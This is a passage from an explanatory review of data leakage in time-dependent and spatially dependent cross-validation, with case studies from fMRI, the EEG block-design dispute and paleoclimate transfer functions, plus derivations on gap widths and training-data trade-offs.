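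Trimming makes sense for fMRI because the scanner measures blood flow, which responds to each word with a delay and over several seconds. The first scan of a test block therefore partly reflects words from the end of the training block before it, and noise carries over too. Because of the slow response, encoding models often include the activations for earlier scans as extra inputs. Binhuraib and colleagues found that in two of their datasets, predictions improved until these inputs reached back about 9 to 12 seconds, or up to six scans at one scan every 2 seconds.

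The baseline that Hadidi and colleagues used can't detect this kind of leakage. Its features never extend beyond a passage, sentence or story, so it scores zero under their contiguous splits whether or not neighbouring blocks share information. The LITcoder library contains a version without such breaks. It sets the similarity between any two time points i and j to

$$A_{ij}=e^{-|i-j|/\ell},$$

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity declines with distance. A singular value decomposition then turns this matrix into a chosen number of features for each time point. With ℓ = 300, adjacent points have a similarity of 0.997, and points 300 steps apart have 0.37. Because the similarity continues across the edges of a fold, these features can still score above zero under a contiguous split.

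A time-only baseline is useful well beyond neuroscience. It replaces the real inputs with functions of time and keeps the split, model and scoring method the same. If the baseline does well, a model can do well under that split without learning what the analyst cares about. On the icebreaker data, for example, a random forest given only the time stamp would probably do very well under a random split. The baseline also works for classification, including EEG experiments in which each class fills one stretch of time.

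Under a contiguous split, a baseline may score well because a real trend continues into the test block, and a forecaster could legitimately use that trend. A baseline score of zero rules out only the kinds of time dependence that the baseline's features can express.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) applies a stricter version of the idea. It uses blocked cross-validation, fits every preparation step on training data only, and compares each language model with several artificial controls, including random features with matching autocorrelation. It counts only a language model's improvement over the strongest control.

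### The benchmark in 2026

Researchers can test new language models on these datasets through Brain-Score, a public benchmark platform. In February 2026, a contributor to its code proposed ridge regression and folds that keep related samples together (BKHMSI, 2026). Schrimpf agreed to use ridge regression from then on but asked to keep the original versions for reference. Another maintainer pointed out that grouped folds would change the older versions' results, and suggested leaving grouping off by default. Old and new brain scores are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and dataset.

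*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) used Brain-Score's code in November 2026, with folds grouped by passage, story or sentence. The folds were random for a fourth dataset, Tuckute2024, which consists of 1,000 sentences that the models processed one at a time. Parra trained small versions of GPT-2 on either simple English stories or computer code, and compared them with untrained copies. The table gives the correlation with brain responses, averaged over all layers and not divided by a noise ceiling.

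| Dataset | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on English clearly outscored models trained on code on the first two datasets but not on the others. On Fedorenko2016, models trained on English scored no higher than models with random weights. The untrained models scored 0.175 there, so we can conclude little from a positive brain score alone, even when the regression is tested on whole sentences it was not trained on. Parra recommends reporting how much higher a trained model scores than an untrained copy with the same architecture.

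## Decoding images from EEG: when each class was recorded in one stretch of time

Encoding studies predict brain activity from what a person reads or hears, while decoding studies infer what a person saw from their brain activity. In the reading experiments, contiguous splits gave a usable test because passages on the same topics remained in the training set. One well-known decoding experiment showed all the images of a class in a single stretch of time, so no split of its data can give a usable test.

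The experiment used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2016) first reported about 40% accuracy with seven people and 32 electrodes. In 2017 they published a version with six people and 128 electrodes. Each person looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes such as dogs, pianos and pizzas. The 50 images of a class followed one another at half-second intervals in a 25-second block. The screen then stayed black for 10 seconds before the next class.

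The team trained an LSTM to predict the class of each image from 440 milliseconds of EEG. It was right for 82.9% of the test images, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29% with 12 classes. They later used the same data to generate pictures that supposedly showed what people had seen.

### A label that depends only on time

The team put 80% of the images in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 10% in the test set, with every class in each set. Each class had about 40 training images and five test images. If the assignment within a class was random, about 96% of the test images had a training image of the same class directly before or after them.

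EEG also drifts. Skin potentials, the contact between electrode and scalp, and the person's alertness all change over seconds or minutes. A model can therefore learn what the signal looked like during each block. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, describe what happens when a recording x contains no information about the image at all. In slightly simplified form, with b standing for the block,

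$$P(\text{class}\mid x)=\sum_b P(\text{class}\mid b)\,P(b\mid x).$$

In the 2017 design, each block b contains only one class, so P(class | b) is always 0 or 1. A model that can identify the block can therefore identify the class, even if the signal contains no response to the image.

No way of splitting these data gives a fair test:

| Test data | Training data for the same class | Problem |
|---|---|---|
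| Scattered images | the same 25 seconds | the model can recognise the block |
| Last 5 seconds of each block, after a 5-second gap | first 15 seconds of the same block | each test image is still closer in time to its own class than to any other |
| Whole blocks | none from that person | the model cannot learn the class from that person |
| One whole person | blocks from the other five people | EEG differs greatly between people, so a low score is hard to interpret |

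### Random images and arbitrary labels

The main critique, *Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018), came from a team at Purdue University and began by reanalysing the 2017 data. The team gave the LSTM a single millisecond from each trial, chosen at random from the time the image was on screen, and it still reached 92.9% accuracy. One reading per electrode can't capture the course of a response to an image, which unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, but it can easily capture a slow drift.

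They also trained the models on five people and tested them on the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. Xu and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data may rely on drift even when drift can't help it on the test set. The model could then fail on a new person even if the recordings contain some real response, so the fall to chance is weaker evidence against a real response than it seems.

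*The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, by Li, Johansen and colleagues, gave clearer evidence from new recordings, of one person in the version first posted and six in the published version. Each person saw the 2,000 images at least once in the original blocks and once in random order, still in groups of 50 with 10-second pauses between groups. The team also tried arbitrary labels on the random-order recordings, giving all 50 images in a group the same label regardless of what they showed.

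Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues list the results for each person in *Confounds in the Data*. The table gives the range over the six people for a convolutional network. The test images always came from the same groups as the training images. The filter removes everything outside 14 to 71 Hz, including slow drift in the voltage.

| Order of images and labels | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| One class per block, true labels | 72–99.5% | 38–71% |
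| Random order, true labels | 2.2–3.6% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Random order, one arbitrary label per group | 94.5–100% | 19–84% |

The result with arbitrary labels is the strongest evidence, because the network scored as well on them as on real classes shown in blocks. The chance-level results with true labels are weaker evidence, because each class had only 50 images, shown without pauses, and a real but weak response could go undetected in so little data.

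The 2017 paper described the same filter, but its authors later told the Purdue team that the description was a misprint and that they had not applied the filter. When Li and colleagues removed the low frequencies from the 2017 data, the original model's accuracy fell from about 93% to about 30%.

Five people saw the block version twice, so classifiers could be tested on a separate recording of the same person. For one participant, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on one unfiltered recording and tested on the other, with the classes in the same order, reached 33% accuracy. That participant also made a third recording with the classes in a different order. In tests between it and the other two, none of the eight EEG classifiers exceeded 6.7%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the time since the start of a recording also reveals the class. Presumably the signal drifts in a similar way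 each time, as the person tires or the electrodes settle. Testing on a separate recording therefore doesn't remove the problem if the classes appear in the same order.

Li and colleagues also tested the claim that brain signals can help computers recognise images. Spampinato and colleagues had trained a vision system to convert images into features learned from EEG, then used those features to classify 30 new kinds of object. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG features with random numbers that were similar within each class. The classifier was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the vision system's own features, so the method's success is not evidence about the brain.

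### The reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded that slow activity had inflated the original 83% accuracy. They argued that the critique's other findings were due to poor recordings at Purdue. Using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, the 2017 model reached 21.8% accuracy on the original data, and a newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8%.

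They supported this with two further tests. In one, they gave the trained models EEG from the 10-second black screens between blocks. If the models classified EEG by its time of recording, they should often have predicted the class shown just before or after the black screen. The models did so in 3.8% to 9.1% of cases, where chance is 5%.

In the other, they repeated the random-order experiment with six people and half as many images. Models trained on everyone together got 5.1% to 11.4% of the arbitrary labels right, at most nine percentage points above their chance level of 2.5%. Li and colleagues had reported about 50 points. (The repeat's 1,000 images fill only 20 groups of 50, so with one label per group, chance would be 5% and the inflation even smaller.)

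The recordings differed in several ways:

| | 2017 data | Li and colleagues | Palazzo and colleagues' repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per person | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Length of a session, with pauses | about 6 minutes | 23 minutes | about 12 minutes |
| Breaks | between four sessions | none reported | none |
| Training data | all people together | one person at a time | both |
| Accuracy on arbitrary labels, one person at a time | – | 53.3% | 19.6% |

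The last row is for the same type of network with nearly the same filter. Palazzo and colleagues argue that people stop paying attention during long sessions, which leaves mostly drift in the signal. Their comparison shows that the size of the effect varies greatly between recordings, but it does not isolate session length, because the laboratories, equipment and number of images also differed.

Breaks between sessions might even inflate a model's accuracy. Each 2017 session contained ten of the 40 classes. If the signal changed between sessions, a model that could identify the session would only have to choose among those ten.

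A flexible network trained on everyone together can still learn a separate pattern for each person, because the training set contains the test person's own block. Palazzo and colleagues also argue that this training forces a model to ignore one person's drift, but their own results show that it does not always do so. When they added a strong artificial time pattern to the random-order data and tested the networks on arbitrary labels, training on everyone together lowered the accuracy of one network from 47.2% to 3.0% but raised that of EEG-ChannelNet from 52.1% to 71.9%.

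The nine-point figure also depends on which frequencies are kept. With a 14–70 Hz filter, EEG-ChannelNet got 15.8% of the arbitrary labels right after training on all subjects together, and it reached 40.5% on the block data. That difference is the best evidence in the reply that the 2017 recordings contain some response to the images, though it may have other causes, because the two datasets differ in size and number of sessions.

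The test on black screens has a similar weakness. When the images stop, the person's eye movements, muscle tension and brain activity probably change. A model that recognises a block by drift combined with viewing activity could then fail on the black screen, even though it was recorded only seconds later.

None of these tests changes the split that produced the 48.8%, in which test and training images come from the same blocks. Li and colleagues showed that such a split can give high accuracy for meaningless labels. Palazzo and colleagues showed that it can inflate accuracy much less than it did at Purdue, but they could not measure how much of their 48.8% came from the images.

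### The dispute after 2020

In a comment that first appeared in October 2021, Ahmed and colleagues retested EEG-ChannelNet. It scored between 1.7% and 2.8% for every person on images in random order. A few other networks did slightly better than chance without the filter, reaching up to 4.6%.

Palazzo and colleagues object that showing images in random order suppresses the responses a model needs. A new image appears every half second, while the brain is still processing the previous one. In a block, both images belong to the same class, so they argue that the overlap does no harm. They also think people notice the class more easily after seeing 50 images of dogs in a row.

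Images can still be decoded even though the EEG responses to them overlap. *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (2026) analyses fast presentations in which a single window of EEG contains responses to five images. A model that accounts for the overlap can decode all five, and on single trials it outperforms every published model in the comparison.

Another way to strengthen a weak response is to average many trials of the same class. Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, did this with a large new dataset that avoids the confound with time. Some of the methods did better than chance, but EEG-ChannelNet did not. In the latest paper in the exchange, *Rebuttal to "Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations'"* (December 2024), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues call this evaluation ineffective and unfair, and say that its claims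 have no basis in cognitive neuroscience. The argument is now about how well EEG-ChannelNet works on data without this confound, but a better result there would not make the 2017 test valid.

### Recordings from watermelons

Xu and colleagues tested decoding on recordings that contained no brain activity. They put a 64-electrode cap on each of ten watermelons and recorded for more than an hour. They then cut the recordings into 25-second blocks with 10-second pauses between them, and labelled the blocks as if each watermelon had watched the 2017 images. A simple network classified randomly chosen half-second samples with 88.8% accuracy.

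They did the same with EEG from ten people who had listened to speech and seen none of the images, and the network reached 69.8%. This result is a better guide to human experiments than the watermelon result, because a watermelon has no changing brain activity to obscure the drift.

The team also imitated experiments on emotion and on the direction of a listener's attention. Each class in these experiments occurs in several blocks, so one can hold out whole blocks.

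| Imitated experiment | Chance | Watermelons, random split | Watermelons, blocks held out | People, random split | People, blocks held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 image classes | 2.5% | 88.8% | impossible | 69.8% | impossible |
| 4 emotions | 25% | 88.7% | 24.7% | 74.4% | 25.3% |
| 2 directions of attention | 50% | 82.7% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 59.3% |

Holding out blocks removed the false accuracy in almost every case. The 59.3% result has a standard error of 4.1 points, so it may be due to chance, although a little leakage is also possible.

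In another test, the network trained on 34 of the image classes and then classified blocks from the other six. It could not choose the right class, so the team checked whether it chose one from a neighbouring block. When they picked the six classes at random, it did so for 79% of the watermelon samples and 78% of the human ones. This resembles the test on black screens, except that nothing about the task changed between blocks and the network clearly detected when the samples were recorded.

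Convincing images from a generative model don't show that it decoded brain activity either. Xu and colleagues trained an image generator on the watermelon data. In a test with 50 possible classes, its images matched the class assigned to the recording 27% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

The experiment also bears on filtering. Palazzo and colleagues considered it unlikely that drift affected frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, because such waves repeat many times a second. Yet Xu and colleagues got high accuracy in every frequency band. A fast wave can change slowly in strength:

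$$x(t)=A(t)\cos(2\pi f t).$$

With f = 70 Hz, a filter that removes slow waves leaves this signal and its amplitude A(t) in place. If A(t) rises and falls over minutes, the model can still use it to estimate roughly when the recording took place. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the strength of human brain rhythms to be correlated over several hundred seconds.

A useful control for any experiment with a fixed schedule is to apply the same labels, split and model to a recording that cannot contain the effect, such as one from a watermelon or a resting person. Unlike a time-only baseline, this control includes the drift of the real equipment. A high score shows that the design is unsafe, but researchers cannot subtract it from the real experiment's score to correct the result. If drift alone gives 70%, a result of 83% does not mean that 13 points come from the brain, because the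 amount of drift differs between recordings and the model may use both sources at once.

### How common the problem is

Li and colleagues checked 122 papers that classify EEG data. About a third appeared to have the problem, a third appeared free of it, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. Ten papers used the 2017 data. These shares may not hold for the whole field, because the team drew the papers from one survey and from work that cited the studies the team was criticising.

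They also found about a dozen papers that split the data in a way that brought the problem back, even though the original researchers had arranged their blocks to avoid it.

*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines an EEG dataset in which people wrote all examples of a letter in one period. The classifier mostly confused neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than only letters with similar shapes. Random errors would fall on a neighbouring letter about 8% of the time. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, the classifier was probably recognising the time of recording. Researchers can check any dataset the same way by sorting the classes by recording time and counting the errors between neighbours.

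Kilgallen (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, describes a related leak. Many experiments show the same picture several times to obtain more training data. If some repetitions are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can recognise the particular picture without learning anything about its category. Kilgallen found 16 publications with this problem, all using the same dataset, and showed that the same procedure could seem to prove extrasensory perception.

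At least some researchers have become more aware of the problem. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) cites leakage from blocks as a known problem and tests its model on object categories absent from training, using data recorded while images were shown in rapid succession.

### Repeating each class in separate blocks

The remedy has to come before the recording. The experimenter shows each class in several short blocks, spread over separate runs, and draws a new random order for every run. The analyst then holds out a whole run at a time. Here is the principle with four classes, where each letter stands for ten images:

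```
one block per class   AAAAA  BBBBB  CCCCC  DDDDD
five separate runs    CADB   ADBC   DBCA   BCAD   ABDC
```

If the third run is the test set, the other four runs still contain every class. Recognising when a training block was recorded no longer helps a classifier identify the class, because each period contains all four classes.

This doesn't have to take longer. If 40 classes of 50 images each are split across five runs, each run has 40 blocks of ten images, and each block lasts 5 seconds. With 2-second pauses between blocks, a run takes 280 seconds and all five take 1,400, the same as the 2017 experiment not counting its breaks. People can rest between runs, which addresses the objection about attention, and they still see ten images of a class in a row.

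The order of the classes has to be random in each run because drift repeats from the start of every recording. A strict rotation, in which a class never has the same position twice, biases the test in the other direction. Every class in the held-out run would appear at a position it never had in training, so a model that relied on position would score below chance.

Showing single images in random order separates class from time even more thoroughly, but responses to different classes overlap more. If pictures repeat between runs, the analyst also has to keep all repetitions of a picture on the same side of the split.

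Published datasets should include the time and order of every trial. Spampinato and colleagues released their recordings already cut into trials, and Li and colleagues had to get the order of the images from them, which they did for only one person. Without that information, later users cannot tell which trials came from the same block, and may unknowingly put trials from one block in both the training and test sets, even where the original researchers had kept the blocks separate.

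## How wide a gap to leave, and what it costs in training data

The EEG experimenters could have avoided their problem by changing the recording schedule, but an analyst who already has the data can only decide how much of it to delete around each test block. Too narrow a gap makes the score too good, while too wide a gap makes it too bad by removing data the model could have trained on.

Li recommends a gap of

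$$g = H + c\,\tau, \qquad c \approx 2 \text{ to } 3,$$

where H is the label horizon and τ is the dependence scale. The analyst knows H from the definition of the label but has to estimate τ. Li suggests measuring it as a half-life, the number of steps over which the autocorrelation falls by half. Observations one half-life apart are still far from independent, so the rule multiplies τ by two or three. With five-day labels and a half-life of seven days, the gap is 19 to 26 days.

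A gap of two half-lives leaves a quarter of the autocorrelation, and a gap of three leaves an eighth. In the theory behind the rule, however, dependence shrinks in proportion to e^(−d/τ), so a gap of 2τ leaves 14% and a gap of 3τ leaves 5%. Because τ is 1.44 times the half-life, gaps set in multiples of τ are longer, and an analyst with plenty of data can use them.

### Reading the scale from an autocorrelation plot

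An autocorrelation plot shows the estimated correlation between values d steps apart, for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

$$r_d = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-d}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t+d}-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

Take a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. Its true autocorrelation at distance d is 0.9 to the power d:

| Distance d | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 |
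|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The curve passes 0.5 between steps 6 and 7, so the half-life is about 6.6 steps and the rule adds 13 to 20 steps to the label horizon.

A common alternative is to find the distance at which the plot first enters the band ±2/√n, which most software draws. For the same process, that happens at 27 steps with 1,000 observations but at 19 steps with 200. The band also assumes an uncorrelated series, so it is too narrow here. At long distances, the standard error of the estimates is about three times what the band implies, so the plot can leave the band again by chance. The half-life is easier to estimate because the correlation is still large at that point.

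The analyst also has to choose what to plot. Roberts and colleagues start with the raw data, because a flexible model may have fitted the dependence and left residuals that look independent. They treat the range of residual autocorrelation only as a minimum block size. For share returns, Li warns about volatility clustering, which shows up in a plot of squared returns even if the returns themselves have almost no autocorrelation. Estimating τ from daily returns rather than overlapping labels avoids counting the label horizon twice in the gap.

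A trend keeps the plot high indefinitely, and a seasonal cycle makes it keep swinging up and down. No gap can remove either effect, so it makes sense to subtract the trend and the cycle before estimating τ.

### Choosing h from the model's own errors

An autocorrelation plot depends only on the data, but two models can need very different gaps on the same data. Three methods that also account for the model come from climate research, where the gap is a distance in kilometres.

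Researchers reconstruct past temperatures from fossil plankton or pollen. They train a model on modern samples from places where the temperature is known, then apply it to fossils. Samples from nearby places resemble each other, so the researchers test the model with h-block cross-validation, deleting every training sample within h kilometres of the test sample. Trachsel and Telford (2016), in *Estimating unbiased transfer-function performances in spatially structured environments*, compared three ways to choose h:

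- With an independent test set, they measure the model's error on samples from a distant region, then choose the h at which h-block cross-validation gives the same error.
- With the variogram range, they fit a simple model and plot how much its errors differ between two places against the distance between them. The curve levels off where the errors become unrelated, and that distance is h.
- With the variance-explained method, they simulate many artificial climate variables that vary as smoothly over the map as the real one. A model should be able to predict such a variable only as far as it happens to correlate with the real one. They increase h until the model's apparent skill falls to that level.

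The table gives their results for three published datasets. The errors are root-mean-square errors, and the sunshine errors are in percentage points of the maximum possible sunshine.

| Data | Error with no gap | h from independent test set | h from variogram | h from variance explained | Error with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic plankton, summer sea temperature | 1.0 °C | 700 km | 850 km | 850 km | 1.8–1.9 °C |
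| Arctic pollen, July temperature | 1.4 °C | – | 290 km | 300 km | 1.9 °C |
| Arctic pollen, July sunshine | 2.3 points | – | 720 km | 450 km | 4.5–5.4 points |

The choice of h hardly affects the conclusion about sunshine. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 5.3 points, so the model is nearly useless even with the shorter gap. Trachsel and Telford (2023), in *H-block cross-validation*, repeated the plankton analysis on 300 of the samples and obtained 761, 794 and 900 km.

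In simulations, the independent test set and the variance-explained method gave similar values of h. The variogram usually gave a larger value, which varied a lot between simulations. Trachsel and Telford explain that the variogram captures all the spatial correlation in the errors, including correlation too weak to help a model predict. They recommend using the variogram and the variance-explained method together and taking the shorter h. An independent test set is rarely available, and a distant region may differ in other ways that raise the error.

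In the simulations, the gap needed also depended on the model. One model predicted by averaging the climate at the places with the most similar species. It needed a larger h when the other environmental influences varied more smoothly over the map. A cruder model, which gives each species a preferred temperature and averages those temperatures over the species present, needed no gap.

The advice to take the shorter h seems to contradict Roberts and colleagues, who call the residual range a minimum. Much of the disagreement comes from considering residuals of different models. Trachsel and Telford compute the variogram from the residuals of the crude model, which leaves most of the spatial correlation in its errors. Roberts and colleagues warn about flexible models that have absorbed that correlation. It is therefore safer to take residuals from a simple model for a time series too.

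The variance-explained method also works for data ordered in time. The analyst simulates series with the same autocorrelation as the target and trains the model to predict them from the real inputs. The gap is wide enough once the model predicts the simulated series no better than their chance correlation with the real target would allow.

### When dependence fades slowly

The rule assumes that dependence takes equally long to halve each time. In some series, each halving takes longer than the last. Suppose the autocorrelation at distance d is 1/√d. It reaches 0.5 after four steps, so the rule adds only 8 to 12 steps to the label horizon, and the autocorrelation at that distance is still about 0.3. It takes 400 steps to fall to 0.05 and another 1,200 to halve again. If it instead halved every seven steps, it would reach 0.05 after 30 steps and halve again after seven more.

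An analyst can check for this by comparing the first two halvings on the plot. If the second takes much longer than the first, a gap based on the half-life is too short, and a long enough gap may remove most of the training data. Roberts and colleagues note that, for data on a map, no arrangement of blocks makes the folds independent if dependence reaches over more than half the mapped area's extent. The same limit applies in time, because no point in a series is more than half the series away from the middle.

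In such cases, reporting the score for several gap widths is more informative than picking one. In their paper on *mlr3spatiotempcv*, a software package for splitting data in space and time, Schratz, Becker and colleagues (2024) mention a similar tool for maps that relates the prediction error to the distance from the training data. If the error is still rising at the widest gap the data allow, the score at that gap may be too optimistic.

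Drift is a separate problem that no gap can fix. It can occur even in a series of independent values if their distribution changes over time.

### An inequality for every design

Li proved that every way of splitting a series of T observations has to trade training data, test coverage and distance from the future against one another. The theorem uses four quantities:

| Symbol | Quantity | Definition |
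|---|---|---|
| α | training fraction | size of the smallest training set in any fold, divided by T |
| β | test coverage | share of the series that serves as test data in at least one fold |
| Λ | future data used | the largest amount of training data that lies after a test point in the same fold, divided by T |
| δ | distance to the future | fewest steps from any test point to the next later training point in its fold, infinite if there is none |

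If every fold trains only on the past, the limit already quoted for walk-forward validation applies:

$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 .$$

To prove this in symbols, let p be the earliest test point across all folds. At most T − p + 1 points can serve as test data, so βT ≤ T − p + 1. The fold that tests p trains only on points before p, so αT ≤ p − 1. Adding the two inequalities gives (α + β)T ≤ T.

If folds may also train on the future, the fold that tests p has up to ΛT additional training points. The second inequality becomes αT ≤ p − 1 + ΛT, and the sum becomes

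$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda .$$

Any design in which α and β add up to more than 1 must therefore train on at least that much future data. It also can't keep all of that data far away. Between a test point and the next later training point, every point is missing from the training set, as is the test point itself. There are at least δ such points, and no fold leaves out more than (1 − α)T points, so δ ≤ (1 − α)T. With 1,000 observations and a training fraction of 0.9, at least one fold trains on a point no more than 100 steps after one of its test points. Li combines these results into a single inequality:

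$$\alpha + \min\{\beta,\ \delta/T\} \le 1 .$$

These results only count points, so they hold for any data and any model. They don't measure how much harm the future data do.

### How leakage depends on distance

The width of the gap needed depends on how quickly the influence of the past fades. Li measures this with the mixing coefficient β_mix(d), which is unrelated to the coverage β. It is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the real series and an artificial one in which everything up to a given date is independent of everything from d steps later onwards. The coefficient is 0 if these two parts of the real series are independent and close to 1 if the past almost determines the future.

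Let ℓ be the model's loss at a test point, and suppose that it always lies between −M and M. Let ℓ̃ be the loss if the future training data had the same distribution but no connection with the test point or anything before it. Then

$$\big|E[\ell]-E[\tilde\ell\,]\big| \le 2M\,\beta_{\text{mix}}(\delta),$$

where δ is the distance from this test point to the next later training point. The proof relies on a known result in probability theory. It is possible to construct an unconnected copy of the future training data that differs from the real data only with probability β_mix(δ). If the two are the same, the losses are the same, and if they differ, the losses differ by at most 2M.

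The bound depends on the distance to the future data but not on the amount of it. For example, suppose β_mix(d) = e^(−d/10) and a series of 1,000 points is split into ten folds. The table gives the average coefficient over the test points of an interior fold.

| Split | Average mixing coefficient |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.90 |
| Contiguous | 0.095 |
| Contiguous, 20 points deleted after the block | 0.013 |

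All three use nearly the same amount of future data. Li's experiment on random returns shows this pattern, where switching to contiguous blocks removed most of the false skill.

Training data from before the test block add a similar term, based on their own distance from the test point. This term matters to an analyst who wants to know the error on a period unrelated to the training data, but a forecaster who will always have recent data can ignore it.

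The bound covers the worst possible model, so the real leakage is often much smaller. For example, an autoregressive model with enough lags has strongly dependent rows, but shuffling them before the split does little harm. Li gives a version of the bound that includes only the dependence a given model can exploit. Neither coefficient can be read from an autocorrelation plot, which shows only the linear relation between pairs of values, but the half-life is a practical substitute.

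### Four designs side by side

The table applies Li's formulas to a series of 1,000 observations, with a label horizon of H = 5 and an embargo of h = 20. The hold-out design tests once, on the last 20% of the series, and the walk-forward design tests on the second half in ten blocks. Both leave a gap of five observations before each test block.

| Design | Smallest training fraction (α) | Average training fraction | Coverage (β) | Future data used (Λ) | Steps to the nearest future training point (δ) |
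|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| Walk-forward | 0.495 | 0.720 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| Contiguous 10-fold | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.900 | 1 |
| Purged 10-fold with embargo | 0.870 | 0.873 | 1 | 0.875 | 26 |

Contiguous k-fold with a training fraction of 0.9 and coverage of 1 uses exactly as much future data as those values require (0.9 + 1 = 1 + 0.9). Purging and the embargo barely reduce that amount, but they increase the distance from the test block to the nearest future training point from 1 step to 26.

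A hold-out that tested on the entire second half would have the same smallest training fraction and coverage as the walk-forward design. But its only model would train on 49.5% of the data, while the walk-forward models train on 72% on average. For m equal, non-overlapping test blocks and training on the past alone, Li proved that

$$\bar\alpha + \frac{m+1}{2m}\,\beta \le 1,$$

where ᾱ is the average training fraction. As coverage approaches the whole series, the average training fraction can't exceed about one half, however many blocks there are.

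### Two training budgets

An interior fold of purged k-fold loses H points before the test block and H + h after it. That leaves

$$n_{\text{train}} = T - \frac{T}{k} - (2H+h)$$

training observations. (The earlier example with share prices deleted H − 1 points for label overlap, one fewer on each side, which is enough if returns are independent.)

| | Long series | Short series |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (T) | 1,000 | 200 |
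| Folds (k) | 10 | 10 |
| Label horizon (H) | 5 | 20 |
| Embargo (h) | 20 | 20 |
| Training set without a gap | 900 | 180 |
| Deleted (2H + h) | 30 | 60 |
| Training set with the gap | 870 | 120 |

The long series loses 3% of its training data. The short one loses a third, or three training points for each point tested. An embargo of 20 steps suits a half-life of 7 to 10 steps, so neither example is extreme.

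A full gap on both sides of the block removes 2(H + h) points from each interior fold and shrinks the training sets to 850 and 100 points.

Li advises using fewer folds when k(2H + h) is not small compared with T. That reduces the number of deletions added up over all rounds, but each round then trains on less data, because the test block grows while the gap stays the same. For the short series:

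| Folds | Test block | Deleted | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 130 |
| 200 | 1 | 60 | 139 |

Using more folds gives a larger training set, and Roberts and colleagues recommend making every block its own fold where computing time allows. However, more folds require more model fits, and short blocks put every test point near an edge. A gap that is too narrow then affects all the test points instead of a few.

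### Why small training sets favour simple models

A score from models trained on 120 observations usually overstates the error of the final model, which trains on all 200. Li shows that this bias can't be negative if the series is stationary, more training data never increases error, and there is no leakage. The bias is at most the difference in error between a model trained on the smallest training set and one trained on all the data.

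Pessimistic scores can do harm because the pessimism is greater for some models than for others. Suppose an analyst compares two linear regressions. The larger one has ten coefficients, and its expected squared error after training on m independent observations is about 1 + 10/m, in multiples of the noise variance. The smaller one has two coefficients and omits some weak but real predictors, which raises its noise variance by 5%, so its expected squared error is about 1.05(1 + 2/m).

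| Training observations | Error with 2 coefficients | Error with 10 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (all the data) | 1.061 | 1.050 |
| 180 (10 folds, no gap) | 1.062 | 1.056 |
| 120 (10 folds, with the gap) | 1.068 | 1.083 |

The larger model is better with all the data, and 10-fold cross-validation without a gap would still rank it first on average. Adding the gap ranks the smaller model first. The ranking changes at about 158 observations. In a real series it would change at a larger number, because dependent observations carry less information than independent ones.

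Leakage, by contrast, favours complex models. If a simpler model wins after an analyst widens the gap, the wider gap may have removed leakage or just left the complex model with too little data. To find out which, the analyst can keep the narrow gap and delete as many training points far from the test block as the wider gap removed. If the complex model still wins, lack of data was not the reason it lost with the wider gap.

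For walk-forward validation, Li recommends reporting each round's score against the size of its training set instead of a single average. If the error falls steadily as the training set grows, the analyst can extend the curve to estimate the error of a model trained on the full series. This works only if the later blocks are about as hard to predict as the earlier ones, because training size and calendar time increase together. For stationary series, Burman, Chow and Nolan's correction to h-block cross-validation also addresses the bias from training on less than the full series.

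### Blocks that force a model to extrapolate

Even with plenty of training data, a blocked score can be too pessimistic if the model has to extrapolate, as the solar model does when it is trained on spring to autumn and tested on winter. Roberts and colleagues examined this in two simulations and a case study.

For the first simulation, they generated a species' abundance on a 50-by-50 grid from four environmental variables that changed gradually across it. They trained a random forest on each of 100 such landscapes and took its average error on the other 99 as the true error. Random splits gave error estimates that were far too low. Estimates from blocks, and from single test cells surrounded by a buffer, were much closer to the true error. Leaving out test cells whose conditions did not occur in the training data brought these estimates closer still, so extrapolation accounted for part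 of the remaining difference.

The residuals were autocorrelated out to about ten cells. A buffer of that radius was enough, but the blocks had to be considerably larger, because in a block of 20 by 20 cells with training data all around it, no cell is more than about ten cells from the edge. Koldasbayeva (2025) found that blocks matching the measured range of autocorrelation largely removed the bias in models of where species live, so the required size varies between datasets.

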